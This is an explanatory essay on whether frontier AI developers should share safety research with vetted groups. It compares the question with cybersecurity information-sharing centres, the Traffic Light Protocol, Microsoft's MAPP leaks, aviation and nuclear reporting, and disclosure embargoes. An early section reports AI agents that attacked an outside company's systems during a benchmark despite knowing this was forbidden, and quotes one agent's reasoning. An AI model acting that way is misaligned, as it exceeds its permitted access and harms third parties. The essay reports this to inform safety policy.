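# Sharing AI safety research in confidence: precedents from cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power

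## What restricted sharing of AI safety research is, and where its models come from

Restricted sharing of AI safety research means giving safety findings to a limited group of vetted recipients, under rules about what they may do with them. It is a middle course between publishing the findings and keeping them in-house. Whether to share this way is a question mostly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they do much of the research and compete for the same customers. Other industries faced a similar question decades ago. A bank that spots a new kind of cyberattack, a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway and an engineer at a nuclear plant all have information that their counterparts elsewhere would want, but each also has reasons not to share it.

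### Methods and failures

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended or for checking that it does. One example is the activation oracle, which researchers describe on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. The researchers trained models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language, then tested whether the answers could expose bad tendencies introduced by later training.

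A steerability method is a safety method that makes a model follow whatever principles its developer chooses, good or bad. The usual example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a set of principles, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to them, and the resulting preferences guide a further round of training. The procedure needs no human ratings and runs the same way whatever the principles are. The line between the two categories is blurry, since a tool that detects departures from a developer's principles also helps a developer whose principles are bad.

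A failure report describes a flaw, an attack, an incident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). In July 2026 OpenAI gave a coding benchmark to a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and the agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, although they knew this was out of bounds. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other developers would learn from a useful failure report on this event how the agents got out, what they attacked and which warning signs their reasoning contained.

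### The censorship objection to open publication

Publishing a safety method helps every developer, including one whose government wants models to enforce its ideology. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this objection most fully in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. Researchers commonly define alignment as making AI behave in line with human intentions and values, but the techniques don't determine whose values those are. Ball and Hackemann compare the points at which a developer can intervene. Filtering the training data removes knowledge most thoroughly, but the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Hidden instructions at the start of each conversation take almost no effort to add but change little in the underlying model. Methods built on written principles fall in between, and they suit a censor well because rewriting the principles takes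 less work than gathering new human preferences.

Some of this already happens. Chinese rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values". According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the Chinese regulator has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

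Chinese academics have also published an alignment method with this purpose. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a Chinese-language derivative of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on official news, government websites and policy documents. They then used three other models to generate 64,238 training examples. An "Attacker" wrote provocative questions on subjects such as Taiwan, an "Actor" answered them in line with the desired values, and a "Critic" rejected answers that were evasive or departed from those values. To make the Attacker provocative enough, the team trained it on the bad answers in a published safety dataset. A grading model then scored the final model's answers from 0 to 5 for agreement with China's "mainstream ideology and values", with 3 for a neutral answer and 0 for a refusal. The adversarial stage raised the average score from 3.72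 to 4.80 in Chinese and from 2.06 to 4.59 in English.

So the techniques do transfer, but withholding a new one might not have stopped this team. The Attacker, Actor and Critic all ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, and the general approach had been public for years.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how well such controls work at present. The study put matched political requests to ten models. Chinese-developed models refused the same request substantially more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests for help organising people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in their training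 data and their makers' other choices. The models that refused most were not the hardest to trick into answering. Publishing better defences against such tricks, a staple of safety research, could therefore help a censor.

However, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that on two standard surveys of moral values, Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite Beijing's directive. The two findings are compatible. It seems easier to make a model refuse certain subjects than to change its general outlook, and a state that wanted to change that outlook would gain most from steerability methods better than today's. If so, the objection applies more strongly to future methods than to published ones.

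Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, since badly aligned models also hurt people. They ask for outside audits, benchmarks that detect censorship, and competition among developers, not secrecy. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because a government can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. Their argument is perhaps most awkward for supporters of restricted sharing because it counts the companies that build the models, as well as states, as potential censors. They give the example of Elon Musk changing the Grok chatbot to reflect his own politics. A circle of frontier developers would give steerability methods to these same companies.

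### Publish, keep secret or share with a few

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A competitor may release a model that the withheld method would have made safer, and several companies may pay for the same research. Researchers outside the companies have to guess what insiders already know.

The third choice is to share with vetted parties. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous knowledge, stresses that a developer can choose the audience, timing and level of detail of what it publishes. It adds that disclosure is irreversible, whereas a developer can always release withheld information later. This is a reason to share with a small group first, but it is weaker than it looks, because any harm an unsafe model does in the meantime is also irreversible.

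Their other main argument is that even if nine in ten groups are cautious, the careless tenth may be the most likely to build and release something dangerous, so indiscriminate publication favours the wrong people. This is persuasive for research that makes AI more powerful, but it partly reverses for safety methods, because careless developers need them most. Who should receive the research therefore depends on whether the main fear is accident or deliberate misuse, and a rule that excludes a censor may also exclude a company that is only careless.

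### What developers already hold back

The fullest account of withheld safety research is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by the LessWrong user richbc that draws on public posts and conversations with current and former staff. Richbc is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

Accounts differ on how freely AI companies publish safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, replied to a related question that most research relevant to extinction-level risk is published, but acknowledged that colleagues might meet more resistance. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher told richbc that it was much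 harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. Two researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, subject to a case-by-case weighing of benefits, effort and risk.

The evidence about Google DeepMind comes from journalism. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several members of staff before publication. (An embargo is an agreed period during which those who know something do not publish it.) The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers told it that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses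 in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The embargo covers generative AI papers in general, so these reports show a company delaying research for competitive reasons but give less evidence of how much of that research concerned safety.

Richbc suggests several commercial reasons a developer might keep a safety method to itself. It might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might also have found a technique that works but costs too much to use, and not want to be asked why it doesn't use it. A reader of the essay objected that customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because that risk falls on everyone whichever supplier they choose. The objection seems right, so a reputation for safety would attract customers only when it concerns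 everyday reliability.

There are strong innocent explanations for why safety research goes unpublished. Writing a paper takes time that teams under pressure do not have, and much useful safety work is engineering that no journal would publish. Richbc thinks reasons like these probably account for most unpublished work. Some research should also stay private for a while, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already on sale.

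Evidence from 2026 is more indirect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal the results of stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate. This describes an incentive to withhold results and doesn't show that any developer has done so. Developers also still publish a good deal of safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relative transparency and technical research. Developers do withhold some safety research, but nobody outside can say how much of it matters.

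### Sharing, reporting and response

"Sharing" often refers to several activities that need different rules. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit through which six large AI developers share safety and security information, distinguishes these activities in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

- **Information sharing** is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, runs in several directions and depends on trust.
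- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. It runs one way, and usually the law demands it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, mostly by the affected company's own staff and under time pressure.

Restricted sharing of research is information sharing, as distinct from response or reporting. After the Hugging Face break-in, stopping the agents was response. Notifying a regulator would be reporting, and explaining to other developers how the agents had coordinated would be information sharing.

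The distinction matters because the rules for one channel can reduce what companies share through another. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that companies will tell competitors less about near misses if doing so triggers a duty to tell the regulator. It would keep reporting voluntary for near misses and other minor events, and mandatory for events that meet a precise threshold. The FMF's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow thresholds. The worry about candour is still reasonable, and other industries have had to design their reporting systems to address it.

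### Four precedents

The FMF brief names aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from. Cybersecurity supplies two more models.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which firms in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange information about security threats. Members label what they send with how widely it may be shared, so that the most sensitive items reach only the most trusted recipients.

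In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the product's maker privately and the public later. The embargo in between gives the maker time to prepare a fix. AI researchers have borrowed from this precedent for years. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes how critics of OpenAI's early caution about releasing language models took their concepts from computer security, and notes that these concepts are especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure.

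The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes details that would identify the reporter. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the US nuclear industry's own inspection and information-sharing body. The industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant and grade how well it runs.

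| Precedent | What it shares | With whom | How long the restriction lasts | What holds members to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACs | Attacks, threats and defensive advice | Member firms, by level of trust | As long as the sender's label applies | Membership terms and the risk of losing access |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Security flaws | The product's maker first, then the public | Until a fix is ready or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days | Professional norms, and the finder's freedom to publish |
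| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Errors and near misses | NASA first, then anyone, without names | Permanently for the reporter's identity | Reports are voluntary; protection from penalties encourages them |
| INPO | Plant evaluations, operating problems and good practices | US nuclear operators | Indefinitely for plant evaluations | Pressure from other operators, insurance costs and the federal regulator |

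ISACs, vulnerability disclosure and aviation reporting mainly share information about failures. INPO does too, but it also collects good practices from well-run plants and passes them on to other plants, which makes it the closest of the four to a system for sharing safety methods. Unlike a system for sharing AI safety research, however, INPO has never had to consider how a censor might use what it shares, and a better way to maintain a reactor's pumps is of little use to anyone who wants to harm the industry.

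## Deciding who is admitted: information sharing centres and trust tiers

ISACs began with the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), usually called PDD-63, which Bill Clinton signed in May of that year to protect the power grids, banks, pipelines and telephone networks that the United States depends on. Private companies ran many of them, and an attacker who had found a way into one bank could try the same thing on the next. The directive instructed officials to encourage these companies to set up their own centre to collect reports of attacks and weaknesses, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to the rest of industry and to the FBI.

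The directive left the design to the companies and gave the proposed centre no part in regulation or law enforcement. It suggested modelling the centre on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, which depends heavily on exchanges with people outside the federal government. The directive envisaged a single centre, but industries set up their own. When the US government proposed another one for AI in July 2025, the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do the job.

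### One report's path through a centre

The banking industry's centre is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Under its 2022 *Operating Rules*, staff vet every applicant and admit only regulated financial firms and their trade associations as full members. Companies that sell security products can join on separate terms, but they can't use the alert system or the members' chat. The rules also exclude regulators, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for instance to protect the regulator's own computers. This is probably because banks will share more about a security breach if their regulators can't read what they say.

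Suppose a member bank discovers that criminals have been luring its employees to a fake login page. Its security team reports this through the alert system, by email or in the chat. Software checks that the sender is a member and extracts the "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as the address of the fake page or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It compares these with earlier reports and outside databases, and an analyst at the centre assesses the submission.

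The alert then goes out without the bank's name, unless the bank has agreed to be identified. It carries a label that limits how far readers may pass it on. If the sender has not chosen a label, FS-ISAC applies a fairly strict one. FS-ISAC sends the alert to groups defined by region, common interest or level of membership, rather than to everybody. (FS-ISAC uses the word "tier" for something closer to a subscription level, which determines how many people at a firm can log in.) Some members also receive an automated feed. A second bank can then block the fake page and search its own records for employees who have already visited it.

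Removing the name protects the first bank's reputation, though less so in a small group, where the others may guess it. For delicate matters, the centre has smaller groups within its membership. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* describes communities built around a region, function or line of business, which may hold unrecorded, invitation-only calls during an incident. The board has to approve such a group, according to American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*. Members have also complained about how long news of an attack takes to reach them. Some of the delay comes from victims noticing late, but checking and anonymising reports also takes time, so a centre has to trade speed against care.

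FS-ISAC has liaison staff at the American and British cybersecurity agencies and receives reports from both, but it shares a member's information with them only with that member's explicit permission.

### What the labels allow and what binds a reader

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which security teams had used informally for years before it was standardised. The *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), dates the first formal version to 2016 and the current one to August 2022. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who deal with cyberattacks, published both versions. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

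| Label | Who may have the information | When a sender would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in the room | Acting on it carries a significant risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but the sender wants to keep clients out |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | The recipient needs others' help to act on it, but wider circulation would be risky |
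| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though not through public channels | It would make that community more aware of a problem |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

The labels are less precise than they appear. Unless the sender says otherwise, the "community" for a GREEN item is everyone who works in cyber defence, which is a very large group. Usage also varies. FS-ISAC's rules still use the older name, WHITE, for what is now CLEAR, and they let members pass AMBER items to contractors with a duty of confidentiality, whereas FIRST's standard mentions clients. Senders can add restrictions, and recipients have to ask before sharing an item more widely.

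A label has no legal force on its own. FIRST says that TLP is not a formal classification scheme like the ones governments use for state secrets, and that it does not override freedom-of-information laws. FIRST makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the rules and can follow them. Under the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), the US government honours the labels on information that companies volunteer unless the labels conflict with existing law or policy.

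Recipients keep information confidential because a contract requires it or, if there is no contract, because they want to keep receiving information. FS-ISAC has a contract in which members promise to share confidential information only with people who need it, to report any loss at once and to return copies on request. The promise still applies after a member leaves, so a bank that has left may not pass on the AMBER and RED items it received. Disputes go to a private arbitrator. If a court orders a member to hand over information, the member should try to give the centre enough warning to object.

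Under these rules, information that a member developed independently does not count as confidential. This exception is fair, because nobody should lose the right to use their own discovery because a competitor reported it first. But a dishonest recipient could use it as an excuse by claiming to have developed shared information independently. That claim is more believable for a research idea than for the address of a fake login page, since two teams can easily have the same idea.

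### The arithmetic of leaks

Contracts don't help much if too many people know the secret. If each of n people independently keeps it with probability p, the probability that they all keep it is p^n. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses this to explain why the company, a small AI safety start-up, would not tell every employee everything. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) With 30 people who are each 99% reliable, the chance that they all keep the secret is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

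The same formula gives the largest group a sender should share with. For a 90% chance that nobody leaks, the group can have ten members if each is 99% reliable, but only two if each is 95% reliable. If whole companies join, and 50 people at each of six AI developers read a document, all 300 have to stay quiet. Even if each is 99.9% reliable, the chance that they all do is only 74%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that one person's leaking doesn't change the probability that a colleague will leak. Colleagues share training, habits and loyalties, so their behaviour is probably correlated, which makes the formula too pessimistic. In the extreme case, where either all 30 would leak or none would, a group of 95% reliable people keeps the secret 95% of the time rather than 21%. Even without independence, a group is never more reliable than its least reliable member, which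 is a reason to worry about whom a circle admits as well as how many.

The formula also leaves out time. Conjecture notes that secrets are harder to keep for ten years than for a month. If 99% is each person's chance of keeping a secret for one year, then 30 people have a 40% chance of all keeping it for three. Secrets can also get out without anyone talking, if a thief breaks into a shared server.

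Conjecture acknowledges that when circles are small, teams may duplicate work they can't see and researchers get less help from colleagues. It also argues that most ideas are useful for prompting other people's thinking rather than as solutions, so hiding them wastes nearly all their value.

### Tiers in AI organisations

Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels. Only people named on a written list could know about a "secret" project. A loosely defined group, such as the staff of Conjecture and one other organisation, could know about a "private" project. Anyone could know about the rest. The company advised its staff to use the private level sparingly, because an unclear boundary is hard to enforce. One senior person had access to everything and could veto additions to a secret project's list. The company would fire anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives, but would treat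 honest mistakes more leniently.

These rules covered research that could make AI more capable, and they were meant to prevent accidents. Conjecture left protection against spies to other policies. Between organisations, it relied almost entirely on reputation. Nobody in a small field would trust a leaker again. Conjecture thought this was enough at the field's size in 2022. The AI industry is much larger now, and a person who leaves one employer on bad terms has many others to choose from.

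A current example is METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, often before their release. Competing developers give it confidential information, so a leak could damage several relationships at once. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its funding and policy work as well as its access to models. METR's own test methods circulate fairly freely among its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work. Access is most restricted for unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer made the model, what it can do and when the tests will take place, and only they can see its output.

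A good deal of METR's effort goes into preventing ordinary carelessness. Every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know what it stands for. Each chat channel and document shows its level in its title, so nobody has to remember it. New employees rehearse deflecting awkward questions. They also learn less obvious ways to give things away, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a denial. If someone readily says that METR does not have access to one company's model, declining to answer about another company's suggests that it does have access. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

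This scheme covers one organisation, and each of its clients may have different rules. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue for common tiers across the industry. Their project, funded by Google, drew on workshops with developers, testers and security specialists. They report that developers currently restrict access for fear of theft or leaks, which leaves outside testers without what they need to do the work properly. They distinguish six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals or its training data, and rate the risks of each. A tester would get the least access the job requires, and only for as long as the job lasts. The time limit helps because, with most tiers, it's easy to forget to remove people.

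### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run a much larger sharing group since 2008. Every month it releases fixes for security flaws in its products, and attackers can study what each fix changes and then attack customers who haven't installed it. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives companies that make antivirus software and similar products some of the details in advance, so that they can protect their customers from the day each fix is released. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) reports more than 100 partners.

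Partners receive guidance on how to detect an attack that uses the flaw, and some have received "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates the flaw. In return, Microsoft has required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, to build protections themselves and not to sell tools for breaking into networks. New partners traditionally got 24 hours' notice, while those with a good record who also shared their own threat data could get five days. A partner that did too little with the information risked suspension.

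In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) announced the first known breach. Microsoft had investigated a disclosure of confidential data and found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its agreement. Microsoft expelled the company and tightened its controls, and Wee mentioned no other penalty. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) adds that the information had exposed a major weakness in Windows. The same article reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two more Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers. A worldwide hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group.

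The most serious case is also the least certain. In the summer of 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 companies and government bodies, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed groups backed by the Chinese state. It had told MAPP partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis showed hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July. Microsoft released a public fix the next day, but the hackers soon found a way around it.

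These dates are consistent with a leak, and Dustin Childs, a security researcher, told Reuters that a leak was the most likely explanation. But skilled attackers might have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft has said only that it had several theories. A leak would still be unsurprising in a group this large. If each of 100 partners has a 99.9% chance of keeping a given month's warnings secret, the chance that all of them do is 90% for one month but only 30% for a year.

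In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as China has done since 2021. Those partners instead received a general written description when the public fix was released. The change affected at least a dozen Chinese companies. Microsoft has since built this distinction into its tiers. The lowest tier now receives general information six hours before the monthly release, and the 24-hour tier is open only to new partners not subject to a mandatory disclosure law.

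Basing a trust tier on a company's government rather than on the company itself is awkward, though probably right here. Microsoft did not have to decide whether any particular company was honest, because even an honest company that obeys its country's law would have to pass the secret on. As a result, customers of Chinese security firms now receive protection later. For AI, this kind of rule would exclude even a careful Chinese developer.

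### How much do members share?

A sharing group can keep its secrets and still be useless if nobody contributes. The best figures on contribution come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service that lets companies' and agencies' computers exchange indicators in real time. CISA started it in 2016, after a 2015 law. AIS is easier to join than FS-ISAC, because a company need only sign the terms of use to receive the public collection.

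The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which audits CISA, published a review of the agency's threat-sharing service in September 2024. The number of participants had dropped from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, as The Record reported, and the number of indicators had fallen by 93%. The auditors faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA attributed the fall partly to a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

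A year later DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) brought the figures up to date.

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume of indicators shared through AIS hardly fell when half the participants left in 2021, but it collapsed in 2022 after only a few departures. One of those leaving was the federal partner, which had been supplying about nine million indicators. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor, a private security platform that joined in March and provided 89% of the public collection. For most of its life, AIS has mainly distributed indicators from one or two large contributors rather than enabling exchange among many, and it remains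 vulnerable to those contributors' decisions.

Volume is a poor measure of the service's value. DHS OIG (2022) looked at 2019 and 2020, when participation was climbing to its peak, and found limited progress on the overall quality of the information. For the 2025 review, auditors approached 135 participants, but only 10 gave any feedback. Those they interviewed found the service useful, though satisfied participants may have been more likely to respond.

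Research on commercial and public threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators, suggests how much members could gain by pooling what they know. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared dozens of feeds and found that most had little in common, even when they were supposed to cover the same kind of threat. Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared two leading vendors that sell this information at high prices. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, the overlap between the vendors' indicators averaged between 2.5% and 4%.

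The lists may overlap so little because each observer sees only a small part of what attackers are doing, in which case sharing would help everybody. They may also contain a lot of junk, which would be unlikely to appear on more than one list. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed customers, who were less bothered by gaps in coverage than one might expect. Their analysts had little time, and they preferred a small, well-chosen selection to a large volume of data. That counts in favour of the slower ISAC model, in which a person checks what goes out.

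*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), published soon after the first ISACs appeared, uses an economic model to explain why firms hold back information even though pooling it is valuable. In the model, a firm spends on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. Information from a second firm can replace some of that spending. Sharing therefore lets both firms reach a given level of security for less money, but each is better off if only the other shares.

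A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two banks each want $3 million worth of security. If each shares half of what it learns from its spending, each can spend $2 million and get the remaining $1 million's worth from the other. If the first bank then stops sharing but still receives what the second shares, the second has to spend the full $3 million. Half the benefit of that spending still goes to the first bank, which can cut its own spending from $2 million to $1.5 million.

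The second bank gains nothing by continuing to share, since it will spend $3 million either way. If sharing takes any staff time or causes any embarrassment, the second bank stops too. Each then spends $3 million, when it could have spent $2 million. Even while both banks share, each ignores how its own spending benefits the other, so they spend less than they would if they decided together.

The model leaves out an important factor, which is that members notice who contributes. Banks deal with each other for years, and one that never contributes may not be invited to the next private call. Some groups build this into their rules. MAPP's five-day tier is for partners that send threat data back. FS-ISAC considers how much people have shared when they apply to join the committee that sets a region's threat level, and it generally doesn't count news anyone could find online as a submission.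 AIS had much weaker ways of favouring contributors, and its public collection was open to anyone who signed the terms.

Frontier developers would feel the same temptation more strongly, because they compete more directly over what they would be sharing. A developer might well advertise a better way to make its models behave, whereas banks don't usually advertise that they know about a fake login page their rivals have missed. The developer with the strongest safety team would also give the most and receive the least, much like the big contributors to AIS.

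### Where tiers have held

Successful secrecy rarely makes the news, so the record of it is bound to be thin. The cases still suggest some conditions that help, one of which is that the information stays sensitive only briefly. MAPP's partners normally have to keep information secret for one to five days, although the first SharePoint notice went out two weeks before the fix. Once customers have installed a fix that works, a leak does little damage. The address of a fake login page becomes useless when the criminals move to another. METR's codenames matter most until the model comes out. A safety method could stay sensitive for years, and few of these arrangements have had to protect anything for that long.

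It also helps if the recipients have nothing to gain from a leak. Two banks may be rivals, but the same criminals target both, and neither bank gains much by tipping the criminals off. MAPP had problems when a member might answer to a government that would gain from a leak. A non-disclosure agreement is a weak defence in that case, because the government that wants the information can also protect the company that supplies it.

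Expulsion is a serious penalty when membership is valuable and has no substitute. An expelled security vendor, for example, would get the next month's warnings a day later than all its competitors. The penalty is much weaker if the member already has what it joined to get, since someone expelled for leaking a research method still has the method.

Expulsion also requires the sender to know whom to expel. In 2012 Microsoft traced a leak to one company. In 2025, when it had more than 100 partners, it did not publicly identify a leaker or confirm that there had been a leak, and it restricted a whole class of partners instead.

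## Holding a secret for a fixed time: embargoes in vulnerability disclosure

Microsoft's partners rarely have to keep a secret for more than a few days, because a fix is already on its way, but in most coordinated vulnerability disclosures nobody has written the fix when the embargo begins. If the embargo is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. A longer embargo reduces that risk, but if it is too long, the maker has little reason to hurry and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

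### From private report to joint publication

The researcher first has to show that the flaw is real. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, want to know which versions are affected, what goes wrong and how to trigger it, according to the kernel's *Security bugs* page. They also welcome a proposed fix, since someone who has studied a flaw for a long time often knows how to repair it. The researcher sends all this privately to the people responsible for the code.

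The maker then tries to reproduce the flaw, and sometimes decides not to fix it. In that case Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, publishes the details straight away. It reasons that if the maker sees no vulnerability, there is nothing to keep secret. The team says makers now assess its reports more carefully.

If the maker accepts the report, it writes and tests a fix, often with the researcher's help, because a first attempt may be incomplete or introduce another flaw. The two sides agree on a date when the maker will release the fix with an advisory, and the researcher usually publishes an account of the flaw the same day. Both documents normally cite the flaw's number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

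If a maker never answers, the researcher can give notice and publish anyway, or ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the maker itself. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center counts 45 days from its first attempt at contact before planning publication, so the period runs even if the maker ignores its email. A week or two before publishing, CERT/CC sends the maker and the researcher a draft for comment.

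### Different clocks for different jobs

The 45-day limit dates from October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes the limit as already tough for a large organisation to meet. CERT/CC shortens it when attackers are using the flaw, and extends it when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It won't wait indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often publish on their own to pressure the maker into acting.

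Project Zero gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw. From 2021 until November 2026, it also waited 30 days after a fix came out before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, the team published that day, unless the maker was about to release one and asked for a grace period of up to 14 days. The deadline was seven days instead of 90 if attackers were already using the flaw.

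Many fixes have to pass through several companies. When a chip maker repairs its driver, for example, each phone maker has to build the repair into its own software, often without having known it was coming. To give earlier warning, Willis (2025) announced in July 2025 that Project Zero would publicly name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but give no technical details. In early November 2026 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's image-handling software with a deadline of 28 January.

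Willis expected the notices to be of no real use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws. That was probably right in 2025, but it is less certain now because an attacker can set an AI model to search any product the list names.

The linux-distros mailing list has a shorter limit because it serves a different purpose, which is to give the makers of Linux distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install) time to prepare the same fix. Openwall, a security project, runs the list. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and states a preference for fewer than seven. Anyone reporting a flaw in the Linux kernel must wait for the fix before telling the list. In the first seven months of 2025, Openwall recorded 44 reports with a median embargo of seven days. The longest lasted 20 days, six more than the maximum.

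| Who sets the limit | When the clock starts | How long it runs | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days | Reaching the maker and writing a fix |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Report to the maker | 90 days, then 30 more if there is a fix | Writing a fix, then installing it |
| Linux kernel security team | Fix is ready | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | Testing and large-scale release |
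| linux-distros | Report to the list | 14 days at most | Preparing distributions' own releases |

Openwall admits members based on whether they can use the warning. A distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because the users of a slower one would gain little from a few days' notice. Members may use what they learn only to protect their users and, in rare cases, their own essential systems. A member that leaks information must tell the list at once and investigate how the leak happened. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it.

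### Why makers need a deadline

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting the maker choose when to publish. Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for this arrangement. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. The maker pays for the repair, but its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack, so a maker that controls the publication date has a reason to delay the repair.

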